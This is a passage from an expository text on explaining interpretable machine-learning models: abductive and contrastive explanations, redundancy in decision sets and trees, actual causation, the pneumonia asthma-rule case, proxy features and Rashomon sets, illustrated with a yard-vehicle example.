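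Both parts assume that each condition fixes a reading at a single value, such as "wet = yes". Conditions like "distance below 2 metres" require a definition of an abductive explanation that allows ranges.

The paper calls a condition locally redundant if other conditions in the same rule already imply it. In one example, "age over 10" adds nothing to a rule that also requires a salary, because the example assumes that only adults earn one. A condition is globally redundant if it excludes only inputs for which other rules give the same output. In the path "no fault, obstacle, near", the condition "no fault" is globally redundant because a separate path also stops the vehicle when there is a fault.

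The yard list can become a decision set that meets these requirements. Rules 1 and 2 stay the same, and rule 3 splits into "if no fault, no obstacle, fast and wet, slow" and "if no fault, not near, fast and wet, slow". No input can now satisfy two rules with different outputs, and the rule that fires is an abductive explanation. The set is longer than the list, with 11 conditions in four rules instead of 5 in three. In the list, "else" stood in for the added conditions, so a reader of rule 3 could overlook them.

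The second part of the result needs care when a rule has the same output as the default. Suppose the rules are "if a and b, output 1" and "if not a, output 0", the default is 1, and a and b are both true. The first rule fires, and the two rules cannot apply together. Dropping b would extend the first rule to inputs where a is true and b is false, which the other rule doesn't cover. If the default does not count, b is not redundant, and "a and b" should be an abductive explanation.

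The condition "a and b" is not minimal, because a is enough by itself. If a is true and b is false, neither rule fires and the default supplies the 1. The paper's definitions don't specify whether the default counts as a rule in the redundancy test. If it does, it covers every input, so the rule for a and b is redundant and the result does not apply. Otherwise, this example contradicts the result.

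This difficulty does not arise for rules whose output differs from the default's. If dropping a condition from such a rule never changes the output, another rule must be producing it, because the default would give a different one. In the new yard set, the default is "go" and every rule outputs "stop" or "slow", so an operator can safely read the fired rule as the explanation. An engineer with a different rule set should check each rule whose output matches the default's.

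### What standard learning programs produce

Siala and colleagues then examined whether widely used programs learn models that meet these requirements. They used Orange to learn decision sets and Boomer to learn rules that vote together on the output. They learned trees with scikit-learn, which chooses tests greedily, and Interpretable AI, which searches for an optimal tree. They trained the models on public data sets and gave a SAT solver up to an hour per model to search for overlapping rules, redundant rules and redundant conditions. They also gave the solver basic facts about the inputs, for example that a length of 17 cannot be greater than 30.

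The solver measured negative overlap by checking every pair of rules with different outputs for an input that satisfied both. On average, about 50% of these pairs overlapped in the Orange models and 99% in the Boomer models. Boomer's figure follows from its design, which combines the votes of many overlapping rules to improve accuracy. Orange's figure is more worrying because its rules are meant to be readable one at a time.

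A pair of rules counts toward the 50% if even one possible input satisfies both, whether or not that input ever occurs in practice. The figure therefore does not mean that half of Orange's decisions involved a conflict. The rules were also short, with about three conditions in the longest rule of a typical set, and two short rules that test different features will nearly always overlap.

Counting only recorded cases has the opposite weakness, because two rules that never conflict in the data may still conflict on a new input. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev raise this objection to how Lakkaraju and her co-authors measured overlap when they introduced interpretable decision sets. An engineer would want both figures for a vehicle that has to handle unusual situations.

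Each input follows only one path through a tree, so the paths don't overlap. The weakness of trees is redundancy, as these counts from Siala and colleagues show. The counts cover the models that the solver finished within an hour.

| Trees | Models finished | With local redundancy | With global redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| scikit-learn, predicting a class | 175 | 123 | 175 |
| Interpretable AI, predicting a class | 177 | 82 | 135 |
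| scikit-learn, predicting a number | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Interpretable AI, predicting a number | 28 | 25 | 2 |

Every scikit-learn tree that predicted a class had globally redundant conditions, which made up about a third of all conditions in these trees. Among Interpretable AI trees with any such conditions, the share was about 10%, so searching for an optimal tree seems to reduce redundancy. Trees that predict a number almost never have global redundancy, because two paths rarely end in exactly the same number.

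Local redundancy is less of a problem for a reader. A deep tree may test whether the speed is above 10 and later whether it is above 20, and most people can see that the second condition makes the first unnecessary. Global redundancy is harder to spot because the reason a condition is unnecessary lies on another path.

### Models that always have short explanations

An explanation with no redundancy can still be long, so Cooper, Bousdira and Carbonnel (2025) propose a stricter standard in *Interpretable DNFs*. They call a family of models interpretable if there is a fixed number k such that every decision of every model in the family has an abductive explanation with at most k conditions. They use a separate term, explainability, for how quickly someone can find that explanation.

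Among models in common use, only trees of limited depth meet this standard. A path in a tree of depth k has at most k conditions, so the explanation it contains also has at most k. Decision lists fail the standard even when each rule is short, because a decision near the bottom can depend on every rule above it not applying.

This example covers only whether the yard vehicle stops. It stops if there is a fault, or if there is an obstacle at a short distance. It does not stop if there is no fault and no obstacle, or if there is no fault and the distance is long. Each of these four explanations has at most two conditions, so k is 2.

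Cooper and colleagues consider models with two outputs and yes-or-no inputs. They prove that if each decision can be explained by at most k inputs, 2kᵏ different explanations are enough to cover all the decisions, however many inputs the model has. The limit is 8 for k = 2 and 54 for k = 3, few enough for a safety assessor to review them all.

Models other than shallow trees can also qualify. Suppose a model decides whether there is an obstacle by a majority vote of three sensors. Any two sensors that agree are enough to explain the result, so k is 2. But a tree for this vote needs a depth of three, because it has to check the third sensor when the first two disagree.

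The "DNFs" in the paper's title are formulas in disjunctive normal form. Such a formula amounts to a decision set in which every rule gives the same output and the default gives the other. Cooper and his co-authors study formulas for which both outputs have short explanations. They construct one such family, nested k-DNFs, by arranging conditions in a grid with k rows and k columns. Each rule takes conditions from the left end of one or more rows, up to k conditions in total.

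Cooper and colleagues compared these models with ordinary trees of depth k on 11 data sets and found similar accuracy overall, though the differences on individual data sets could be large. With k = 5, the tree predicted the outcome of tic-tac-toe positions with 91% accuracy, while the better of two nested models reached 78%. On lymph data with k = 3, the better nested model reached 87% and the tree 80%.

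A low k is not always desirable in a safety-relevant system. A vehicle might have fifty rules, each of which stops it for a different hazard, and go by default. One condition is enough to explain a decision to stop, but a decision to go depends on the absence of all fifty hazards. If three conditions were enough to explain a decision to go, the vehicle would go whenever those three held, even if its sensors detected other hazards.

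### Do interpretable models need explaining?

Researchers such as Cynthia Rudin recommend interpretable models for high-stakes decisions, and part of the appeal of these models is that they can serve as their own explanations. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev reply that this works only if a person can inspect the model and, without a computer, find a set of conditions that is sufficient for the decision and has no redundant members. They argue that decision trees, lists and sets generally fail this test. They do not advise against using these models, and they say an important reason to choose them is that programs can quickly compute exact explanations for them.

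The argument is strong for decision lists, where someone who reads only the fired rule may get a wrong explanation. It is weaker for trees, where a path is a correct explanation but may be too long. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev themselves say their conclusion depends on brevity being what makes a model understandable. Their experiments count surplus conditions but do not measure whether those conditions mislead anyone. A reader can easily ignore one extra condition in a path of four, but ten in a path of nineteen are harder to ignore.

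One can also object that the definition of sufficiency covers every combination of readings, including those that cannot occur. MYCIN's alcoholism rule requires the patient to be over 17 to keep the program from asking whether a small child drinks. The plain definition treats a ten-year-old alcoholic as a possible input, so the age condition counts as necessary for the rule to apply.

Siala and colleagues answer this objection by adding constraints on the inputs. If C(x) means that x satisfies the constraints, the test for a sufficient set S becomes

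for every input x with C(x): if xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in S, then κ(x) = κ(v).

The constraint that every alcoholic patient is over 17 makes the age condition redundant, so it can be removed. The rule's other three background conditions remain because they do not follow from the patient being alcoholic. A SAT solver can handle such constraints as further requirements in the same search.

Constraints can shorten an explanation, but the explanation can be wrong if a constraint is false. Suppose the yard engineers assume that the range finder shows a short distance only when an obstacle is in the vehicle's path. Then "near" is enough to explain a stop. The wall beside the lane breaks this assumption, because the range finder shows a short distance with no obstacle in the path, and the vehicle keeps moving. A dirty range finder could also break the assumption.

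Omitting a constraint does less harm than including a false one. Any set of conditions that is sufficient for all combinations of readings is also sufficient for those that can occur, so the explanation may be longer than necessary but is still correct. For safety work, it therefore makes sense to use only constraints that hold even when equipment fails, and to state them alongside the explanation.

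A minimal explanation may also remove information that people need. When the vehicle stops for a near obstacle, "no fault" is redundant, but a mechanic deciding whether to inspect the sensors would want to know it. An abductive explanation can therefore be used alongside the trace. It identifies readings that were enough to determine the output, and the trace supplies the rest.

An abductive explanation may include inputs that the program never tested. Izza and colleagues gave an example in 2020 with four inputs, all equal to 1. On this run, the tree tests only x₁ and x₃, and those two values are sufficient for the decision. But x₂, x₃ and x₄ together are also sufficient, and none of the three can be dropped, although the tree never tested x₂ or x₄. This second explanation is true of the function the tree computes, but it would be a poor guide for someone debugging the program, who can instead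 restrict the search to conditions on the path the program followed.

In the same example, one decision can have several abductive explanations. Suppose the yard vehicle has no fault, no obstacle and a long distance, and is moving slowly on dry ground. It goes by default, and the default rule has no conditions to cite as an explanation. To guarantee this output, an explanation must include "no fault", one reason why rule 2 fails ("no obstacle" or "not near"), and one reason why rule 3 fails ("not fast" or "dry"). This gives four explanations with three conditions each. The number can grow quickly. If a default decision depends on the failure of 20 rules, each with two conditions of its own that both fail, there are 2²⁰ explanations, more than a million.

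Izza and colleagues suggest that seeing several explanations can help people understand both the decision and the model. There can be far too many to read, so someone has to choose among them. The method that frees readings one at a time tends to drop the readings it tries first, so the order determines which explanation it produces. An engineer who wants the explanation to mention things an operator can see, such as the vehicle's speed, can have the program try to free those readings last. "No fault" will appear whatever the order, because a sensor fault alone would have stopped the vehicle.

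## Conditions that would have changed the decision

When a learned rule stops a vehicle, an abductive explanation gives the operator a set of readings that guaranteed the stop. But to get the vehicle moving again, she needs to know which readings would have led to a different output.

### Why this rather than that

People who ask why something happened usually have another outcome in mind. Miller (2019), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, considers this one of the most important findings in the philosophy and psychology of explanation. A "why" question has the form "Why P rather than Q?", even if the speaker leaves Q out. Miller follows the philosopher Peter Lipton in calling P the fact and Q the foil. The foil is often what the person expected, because people tend to ask about events that surprise them.

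Whether an answer is good depends on the foil, the alternative that the question contrasts with what happened. In Miller's example, Elizabeth opens a door. "Because she was hot" explains why she didn't leave it closed, but not why she opened it instead of turning on the air conditioning, since being hot was a reason to do either.

When the yard vehicle has no sensor fault and is moving fast on wet ground with an obstacle near, it stops under rule 2. For someone who expected it to slow down, it is enough to say that there was an obstacle, or that the obstacle was near, because changing either condition would have made it slow down under rule 3. Someone who expected it to go needs to hear about two conditions, since the vehicle would have gone only if the obstacle had been absent or farther away and the speed had been lower or the ground dry.

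In *Contrastive Explanation* (2018), Miller says that the answer to such a question must cite a difference between the two cases, namely a cause of the fact with no counterpart in the history of the foil. This often makes the answer shorter. If a program labels a picture as a beetle and someone asks why it didn't choose "spider", it is enough to say that the animal has six legs. A full account of why it is a beetle would also have to cover its eyes, wings and lack of a stinger.

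Miller's claim that people request only contrastive explanations is probably too strong. He reports that Van Bouwel and Weber reject it because they think some people, typically out of curiosity, ask why something happened without comparing it with an alternative. They think the answer to such a question should be an unbroken chain of causes over time, which accident investigators often need too. Most of Miller's evidence also concerns people explaining things to each other. He does cite user studies by Lim and Dey, who found that "why not" questions about software were common, but this is weaker than his claim that people ask only for contrastive explanations.

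An operator may also type only "Why did it stop?", without naming an alternative. It would be better for the system to let her choose between "rather than slow" and "rather than go" than to assume she means "rather than not stop". Lipton argued that answering that last version amounts to listing all the causes.

### Hitting sets

Logicians define a contrastive explanation as a smallest set of inputs whose change, with the rest held fixed, can alter the decision. As before, let v be the actual input and κ the function from inputs to outputs. A set Y can alter the decision if

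there is a possible input x with xᵢ = vᵢ for all i outside Y, and κ(x) ≠ κ(v).

Y is a contrastive explanation if no proper subset of Y can do the same. For a particular foil, such as "go", the last condition becomes κ(x) = go.

Researchers who study how people use computers often distinguish the terms differently. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) reserves "contrastive" for explanations of the difference between two outcomes and uses "counterfactual" for explanations that give a minimal change to the input. It notes that people often conflate the two. The logical definition is closer to the second meaning, but it identifies only which inputs have to change. A counterfactual explanation usually gives their new values too, as in "it would have gone if the obstacle had been 4 metres away".

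Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020) proved in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* that a decision's contrastive and abductive explanations determine each other. A hitting set for a collection of sets shares at least one member with every set in the collection, and it is minimal if removing any member would stop it from being a hitting set. The abductive explanations of a decision are exactly the minimal hitting sets of its contrastive explanations, and vice versa. The proof relies on a theorem about diagnosing faults that Reiter published in the 1980s.

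The reasoning in one direction is short:

1. Suppose that a set S is sufficient for the decision but has no member in common with some contrastive explanation Y.
2. Then someone could change the readings in Y, and so the decision, while leaving all of S alone. That contradicts the claim that S is sufficient, so every sufficient set must hit every contrastive explanation.
3. Now suppose that S hits every contrastive explanation. The readings outside S cannot include a whole contrastive explanation, so no change to them can alter the decision, and S is sufficient.
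4. The sufficient sets are therefore the same as the hitting sets, and the minimal ones are the abductive explanations.

In the case above, the only abductive explanation for the stop is {obstacle, near}. Either member alone is enough to hit this set, so there are two contrastive explanations, {obstacle} and {near}.

The yard vehicle's default decision is to go. When it goes with no fault, no obstacle, a long distance, low speed and dry ground, the decision has four abductive explanations but only three contrastive ones. The contrastive explanations are the fault reading alone, the obstacle and distance readings together, and the speed and ground readings together. Each corresponds to one rule that could have fired.

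The difference can be much larger. The earlier default decision, which depended on 20 failed rules, had more than a million abductive explanations but has only 20 contrastive ones, each made up of the two readings that would have to change for one rule to fire. For decision trees, *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021) proves that a program can find all the contrastive explanations of a decision in polynomial time, so the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. No such guarantee is possible for listing all the abductive explanations.

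### Two reasons to stop

Suppose the yard vehicle has a sensor fault, an obstacle and a short distance at once. Rule 1 fires and the vehicle stops. The trace shows the fault but not the obstacle, because the program never reached rule 2. Without the fault, rule 2 would still have stopped the vehicle.

The abductive explanations are {fault} and {obstacle, near}, since either is enough to cause a stop. The contrastive explanations are {fault, obstacle} and {fault, near}. Changing the output requires removing the fault and either removing the obstacle or moving it further away.

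Lawyers often use the "but for" test, under which A caused B if B would not have happened without A. The fault fails this test because rule 2 would have stopped the vehicle without it. The obstacle and the short distance also fail because the fault would have stopped the vehicle without them. If this were the only test of causation, none of the three would be a cause of the stop.

The same problem comes up in court. In a standard example from Halpern and Pearl's *Causes and Explanations* (2005), two fires are approaching a house, and fire A burns it down just before fire B would have. Halpern and Pearl would call fire A the actual cause, as they say many juries would, even though the house would have burned down without it.

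They solve this by describing the situation with variables and structural equations, which specify how each variable's value depends on the others. They then apply the but-for test in altered circumstances as well as in the actual ones. If nobody had started fire B, the house would have survived without fire A, so fire A passes. But by the same reasoning fire B also passes, so the definition has to restrict which altered circumstances count.

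Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, offers a simpler restriction. When testing a possible cause, one may hold other variables at the values they actually had, but may not give them new values. A set of facts X is then an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

1. X and the outcome both happened.
2. Some change to X would have prevented the outcome, with some other variables possibly held at their actual values.
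3. No smaller part of X meets the first two conditions.

In a model of the yard vehicle that has only the five readings and the output, changing the fault reading alone does not prevent the stop, whichever other readings are held fixed. The actual causes are therefore {fault, obstacle} and {fault, near}, the same sets as the contrastive explanations.

The result changes if the model also includes whether each rule fired:

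R₁ = fault
R₂ = obstacle and near and not R₁
stop = R₁ or R₂

In the actual case, R₁ is true and R₂ is false. If we hold R₂ at false and change the fault reading to "no fault", neither rule fires and the vehicle doesn't stop, so the fault is an actual cause by itself. The obstacle is not part of a cause, because R₁ stops the vehicle with or without it. This agrees with the trace.

So the same definition gives different causes in different models. Halpern and Pearl consider this an advantage, because it turns a dispute about causes into a dispute about which model better represents the situation. Halpern and Hitchcock (2011), in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, accept that this dependence on the model makes judgements of actual causation subjective. Engineers have less choice of model for the yard vehicle, because they can read in the code that rule 2 runs only if rule 1 fails.

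Suppose instead that the program always checks both rules and stops if either one fires. R₂ then no longer includes "not R₁" and is true in this case, so the fault doesn't pass the test alone even when R₂ is held at its actual value, and it is again only part of a cause. But the two programs stop for exactly the same inputs, so their abductive and contrastive explanations for stopping are identical. An investigator would need the code or the trace to tell which program had run.

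Philosophers still disagree about how to define actual causation. In *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation*, Beckers (2021) counts dozens of papers that try to improve on Pearl's account, and compares twelve formal definitions before recommending one. Halpern says he knows of no convincing way to argue that any definition is the right one.

An investigator can do useful work without settling this question. Suppose the yard vehicle stopped suddenly and a truck ran into it from behind. If her report mentions only the loose cable that triggered rule 1, the company may think that tightening the cable would have prevented the crash, when rule 2 would have stopped the vehicle at the same place. If she relies on the but-for test, she may dismiss the cable and leave it loose. She needs to know which rule fired to explain what happened, and which rule would have fired in its place to explain what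 a repair would have achieved. The trace contains only the first of these, but she can find the second by replaying the decision with the fault reading changed to "no fault", which causes rule 2 to fire.

### Changing a reading and changing the yard

Even this replay could mislead her. It changes only one of the five readings in the program's input, but tightening the cable could change others too. If the loose cable runs to the range finder, the fault may also have caused the "near" reading. The vehicle still stops in the replay because that reading stays the same. After the repair, the range finder might show a long distance, and the vehicle would go.

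Many inputs cannot change independently. If a worker removes a pallet, the obstacle reading and the distance usually change together, unless there is a wall behind it. Rain affects the ground and may also affect how fast people drive. The problem also matters for decisions about people. The EU's highest court has suggested telling them how different personal data would have changed the result. A loan applicant who is told that she would have been approved with a higher salary may have to change jobs to earn more, and her shorter time in the new job could count against her.

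An engineer can rule out impossible inputs by adding constraints to the search, as with abductive explanations. That prevents answers such as "if the patient were a pregnant man", but it doesn't show what else would change after a repair. To show that, the model has to include more than the decision rules. The engineer could add a variable for the cable, with equations for how it affects both the fault reading and the range finder, and then work out the effects of tightening the cable. Those equations are claims about the vehicle's hardware, so she would have to test them on the vehicle.

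### How often a condition is needed

So far these questions have been about a single decision. Someone assessing the vehicle may also want to know how often a condition makes the difference. Judea Pearl introduced probabilities for this purpose. Let X be 1 if the condition holds and Y be 1 if the outcome occurs. Write Y₁ for the outcome that would follow if someone made the condition hold, and Y₀ for the outcome that would follow if someone made it fail. Then:

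- Probability of necessity: P(Y₀ = 0 | X = 1, Y = 1). Among cases with both the condition and the outcome, how often would the outcome have been absent without the condition?
- Probability of sufficiency: P(Y₁ = 1 | X = 0, Y = 0). Among cases with neither, how often would adding the condition have produced the outcome?
- Probability of necessity and sufficiency: P(Y₁ = 1 and Y₀ = 0). Among all cases, how often would the outcome occur with the condition and not without it?

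Suppose the yard log has 10,000 moments, with a near obstacle in 2,000 of them, a sensor fault in 100, and both in 40. The condition is the fault, the outcome is a stop, and only the fault reading changes. The probability of necessity is 0.6, because 60 of the 100 stops with a fault would not have happened without it. The probability of sufficiency is 1, because a fault always stops the vehicle. The combined probability is 0.8, because in 8,000 of the 10,000 moments the vehicle would stop with a fault but not without one.

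These are averages, so the figure of 0.6 doesn't describe every individual case. The investigator's case, which has both a fault and a near obstacle, is one of the 40 in which the fault was not needed.

Chen, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regional Explanations via Causal Sufficiency and Necessity*, used this idea to explain trained models. A rule's conditions mark out a region of possible inputs, but the model may give the same output outside that region. The yard vehicle stops for every near obstacle, for instance, but also for faults. Chen and colleagues look for a region A such that the model gives the target output for inputs inside A and doesn't give it for inputs outside. To score a region, they estimate two shares and multiply them:

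score = (share of inputs inside A with the target output) × (share of inputs outside A without it).

A region that is only sufficient or only necessary therefore gets a low score. Unlike the usual if-then rules, each region has a boundary given by a quadratic formula, which can include squares of inputs and products of two inputs. The program also learns which inputs to leave out.

The team trained a model on each of four public data sets and compared their method with 17 others, 11 of them based on rules. The tasks were to tell edible mushrooms from poisonous ones, predict serious payment problems, detect phishing websites and classify credit risks. The rivals included the optimal rule lists of Angelino and her co-authors and the decision sets of Lakkaraju and her co-authors, which learned from the model's outputs. These are the average scores on test data, where 1 is perfect:

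| Method | Mushrooms | Payment problems | Phishing | Credit risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 0.988 | 0.982 | 0.950 | 0.750 |
| Best of the 17 rivals | 0.966 | 0.881 | 0.893 | 0.720 |
| Optimal rule lists | 0.268 | 0.559 | 0.442 | 0.296 |
| Decision sets | 0.255 | 0.559 | 0.328 | 0.464 |

The new method had the highest score on every data set, but unlike the rule lists and decision sets, it was built to maximise this kind of score. Its lead over the best rival was small on the mushroom and credit risk data. The rules in the lower rows are easier to read than a quadratic formula. On the phishing data, the new method had 9,452 adjustable parameters, and the experiments did not test whether people could understand the resulting regions.

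Chen and colleagues say they treat the trained model, not the world, as the system under study. During training, their program selects some inputs, takes their values from one recorded case, and fills in the rest from another. This keeps an input from getting credit for the effect of another input that usually accompanies it. It can also create cases that could never occur. For example, a loose cable would change both the fault reading and the distance, but the program can combine the fault reading from one moment with the distance from another. A high score is good evidence about how the model behaves, but it doesn't show what would happen if someone fixed the cable.

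### Choosing among many changes

A decision can have many contrastive explanations, and whoever picks one to report can mislead people without saying anything false. Suppose the yard vehicle drove towards a worker, who had to jump clear. Its readings showed no fault, no obstacle, a long distance, low speed and dry ground, so it kept going, which is its default. The company could tell her that the vehicle would have slowed if it had been moving fast on wet ground. That is true, but it distracts from the fact that the vehicle would have stopped if its sensors had detected her nearby.

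Miller notes that if a system is meant to win a person's trust, a convincing explanation could sometimes be considered more important than the true cause. In safety work, choosing an explanation because it is convincing would be a reason to distrust it.

The number of possible answers can be large in practice. Ignatiev and Marques-Silva trained 360 decision lists on 72 data sets and used a program to find every explanation of both kinds for each recorded case. Most cases had a single abductive explanation and many more contrastive ones. The average number of contrastive explanations per case varied by list and reached 20.8. These explanations were short, averaging at most 2.8 inputs, while abductive explanations averaged up to 15.8.

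One reply is to report all the explanations. The program finished each of the 360 lists within half an hour on a laptop, including some with about 2,000 rules. An investigator can read twenty short explanations and can use the full set to spot omissions. According to *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022), an input belongs to some contrastive explanation exactly when it belongs to some abductive one. If the company's answer to the worker mentions only speed and wet ground, anyone with the full set can see that the fault, obstacle and distance readings mattered too.

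An operator with a stopped vehicle has no time to read twenty explanations, so someone has to choose for her. The choice is narrower once we know her foil, meaning the outcome she is comparing with the actual one, and what she can do from where she sits. For example, she may be able to send someone to move a pallet but not to repair a sensor. The engineers could write down the selection rule before the vehicle goes into service, so that nobody can pick a more flattering explanation after an accident.

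## Whether a learned rule is justified

An operator who learns that the yard vehicle would not have slowed on dry ground knows something about its rules, but not whether a vehicle moving fast on wet ground should slow down. There are two ways to answer why a rule is in the model. One is that the rule improved the score on the training cases. The other is that the rule holds in the world, so people who act on it get good results. MYCIN's rules lacked this second kind of justification, and a good score does not provide it.

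### The asthma rule

In the mid-1990s, a research project in the United States tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that doctors could treat the others at home. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) describes the part of the project that learned rules. The researchers had records of 14,199 adults from 78 hospitals, about 11% of whom had died. Their program learned from 9,847 of these patients, and they tested the rules on the other 4,352.

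On one of the project's data sets, the program learned that patients with asthma have a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. Caruana, who had worked on the project, describes this with Lou and colleagues in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). Asthma makes pneumonia much more dangerous for a patient who stays out of hospital. But hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. In slides for a later talk, Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma often seek care sooner.

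Caruana and his co-authors state this explanation without testing it against records of who received intensive care. The project's papers on the rule learner list asthma as an input but do not print the rule. The evidence for the pattern itself is stronger, because Caruana's team found it again two decades later in a new model trained on the same 14,199 patients.

Suppose the program labels a patient with asthma as low risk because of this rule. The trace shows the asthma rule and is faithful, because that rule produced the output. If the doctor then sends the patient home, the patient loses the treatment that made the rule accurate.

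In an invented example, 20% of pneumonia patients with asthma would die if they stayed at home, but only 5% would die in intensive care. If hospitals put all of them in intensive care, the records show a death rate of 5%, well below the average of 11%. The doctor needs the 20% figure, which isn't in the records. More records from the same hospitals would only make the 5% figure more precise.

Ambrosino and his co-authors warned that their data covered only patients in hospital, so any model would predict only the risk of dying there. In *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997) stated the assumption they needed, that a patient with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home, but this is clearly false for patients with asthma.

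Randomly assigning patients to home or hospital would avoid the problem, but Cooper's team considered it unethical because some severely ill patients would be sent home. They suggested instead giving the prediction tool to a random half of the doctors and comparing how the two groups' patients fared, which would test what happens when people act on the rules. *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005) later used records of 2,287 patients, including some treated at home. This was an improvement, but doctors had still decided who went home, presumably choosing those who looked safest there.

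Penalising dangerous mistakes more heavily would not have removed the asthma rule, because the patients with asthma in the records mostly survived, so the rule made few of those mistakes. Ambrosino's team tried such penalties for other reasons. When they penalised both kinds of mistake equally, their rules were right for 90% of the test patients but labelled 422 of the 451 patients who died as low risk. When they penalised a missed death 30 times as heavily as a false alarm, only 15 of the 1,521 patients labelled low risk had died, though overall accuracy fell to 45%. These rules are much safer for patients who get the usual care.

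### Wipers instead of wet ground

Asthma was a medically relevant condition, but treatment had changed the recorded outcomes. A rule can also go wrong because its condition is a proxy, something that usually accompanies the condition that matters. Suppose the yard log has a sixth reading, whether the windscreen wipers are on. The drivers recorded the log in a rainy month, when the ground was rarely wet unless it was raining. In 10,000 logged moments, "wet" and "wipers on" disagree only 12 times: eight times the ground was wet with the wipers off, and four times it was the other way round. The algorithm returns this version of rule 3:

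- Rule 3: else if fast and wipers on, slow.

Replacing "wet" with "wipers on" changes the list's output in at most 12 moments, so the two error rates differ by at most 0.12 percentage points. The algorithm's choice between the two conditions could therefore depend on a few unusual moments in the log, or even on the order of the columns. The algorithm also will not add a separate rule for the eight wet moments with the wipers off, because eight errors are too few to outweigh the penalty for another rule.

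The rule fails when the rain stops but the ground stays wet, because the wipers are turned off and the vehicle keeps its speed on a slippery surface. The explanations from earlier sections do not reveal this danger. The trace correctly shows that rule 3 fired because the vehicle was fast and the wipers were on. It is also true that the vehicle would have gone if the wipers had been off, and an operator in a hurry might take that as a reason to switch them off.

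Testing the list on more of the same data will not expose the proxy. If the engineers set aside a random 3,000 rows of the log for testing, they can expect only three or four moments in which the two conditions disagree. The pneumonia project had the same difficulty because its 4,352 test patients were a random part of the same records, so those with asthma had received the same intensive care as the asthma patients in the training data.

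The engineers need cases in which only one of the two conditions holds. They could hose down the yard on a dry day, have the drivers work with the wipers off, and compare the drivers' behavior with the list's output. The drivers slow down in this case, even though the list's output is not to slow down.

Engineers can also test what affects stopping distance by braking from the same speed on wet and dry ground, each time with the wipers on and then off. Water lengthens the stopping distance, and the wipers make no difference. Switching the wiper reading in the program's input only confirms that the rule list uses the reading.

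An experienced driver who reads rule 3 may object that wipers have no effect on a tyre's grip. Or she may take "wipers on" to mean "it's raining" and accept the rule. A rule that uses a sensible-looking proxy is harder to catch than the asthma rule, which contradicted what doctors knew.

The pneumonia data seem to contain a real proxy of this sort. One input was blood urea nitrogen, which is high in patients with kidney damage, among other problems. The database recorded a zero both when the level was normal and when nobody had measured it. In the newer model, a zero lowers the predicted risk. Caruana and colleagues suggest that doctors tend not to order the test for patients who appear healthy, in which case the zero partly reflects a doctor's impression of the patient. If a hospital stopped ordering the test to save money, very sick patients would also get a zero, and the model would underestimate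 their risk.

### What forty correct cases show

A rule may also be based on too few cases. Suppose a learned rule covers 40 logged moments and is right every time. Its true error rate is the share of a very large number of similar moments that it would get wrong, and 40 correct cases do not show that this rate is zero.

Call the true error rate p. If the moments are independent, the chance of getting all 40 right is (1 − p)⁴⁰. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives

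p = 1 − 0.05^(1/40) ≈ 0.072.

A rule with a true error rate above 7.2% would have less than a 5% chance of getting through 40 cases without an error, so such a record rules out higher rates at 95% confidence. It does not rule out a rate of 7%, or about one mistake in every 14 uses. Lowering the limit to 1% takes 299 cases without an error, and lowering it to 0.1% takes 2,995.

This calculation assumes that someone chose the rule before looking at the 40 cases. A learning algorithm instead searches through many candidate rules and keeps those with good records. In the pneumonia project, the search produced 738 candidates, each of which had to pass a strength threshold and cover at least one patient whom earlier rules had missed.

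Imagine that each of 738 candidates covers 40 cases and has a true error rate of 7.2%. Each has a 5% chance of a clean record, so about 37 of them will have one by luck, and those are the rules the algorithm will prefer. A standard correction divides the 5% by the number of candidates:

p = 1 − (0.05/738)^(1/40) ≈ 0.21.

A rule with a perfect record on 40 cases could still have a true error rate of about 21% if it was chosen from 738 candidates. With 20 yes-or-no readings, a rule can require each reading to be yes, require it to be no, or leave it out, which makes about 3.5 billion possible rules. Correcting for that many candidates raises the 21% figure to 46%. This estimate is cautious, since many of those rules are nearly identical or cover hardly any cases, but it shows that a perfect record on the training data may be weak evidence that a rule is accurate.

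The remedy is to choose a single rule first and then count its mistakes on cases that the algorithm never used. Because only one rule is being tested, 40 correct new cases bring the upper limit on its error rate down to 7.2%.

The new cases also have to be independent. If the vehicle logs ten readings a second, 40 moments may all come from four seconds of one drive over one wet patch, which is closer to a single case. For rule 3, the engineers would do better to count separate drives on separate days.

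The engineers could not have used this arithmetic to find the flaw in the asthma rule, because the limit on p accounts only for chance. Even if the rule had made no mistakes on thousands of patients, they would have had excellent evidence only about how patients with asthma do when they receive intensive care.

### Many models that fit equally well

Even when many cases support a rule, other rules may fit the data just as well, which is called the Rashomon effect. The Rashomon set is the set of all models that score within a chosen distance of the best score.

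The first program to list the whole set for decision trees comes from Xin, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees*. "Sparse" means that the trees have few leaves, the end points that carry the outputs. The score is like the one for rule lists, except that the penalty is for each leaf instead of each rule. A tree t belongs to the set if

score(t) ≤ (1 + ε) × best score,

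where ε is the tolerance that the user picks. The same definition works for the yard lists. If the three-rule list's score of 0.07 is the best and ε is 0.1, every three-rule list with up to 470 errors, rather than the original 400, belongs to the set. The lists with "wet" and "wipers on" both qualify easily.

The program first finds the best score, which it uses to set the cutoff. It then builds trees piece by piece. For each unfinished tree, it calculates the score the tree would have if its unfinished branches made as few mistakes as possible. If even that score is over the cutoff, no way of finishing the tree can belong to the set, so the program discards all of them at once.

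An enormous number of trees can score close to the best. On criminal records used to predict reoffending, Xin and colleagues report 10¹² trees within 15% of the best score. On Monk2, a small benchmark, their program found 10⁸ trees within 10% of the best in about 46 seconds. A common method that samples trees at random found only 488 distinct trees in the same time. Such sampling therefore gives a poor idea of how many good alternatives exist.

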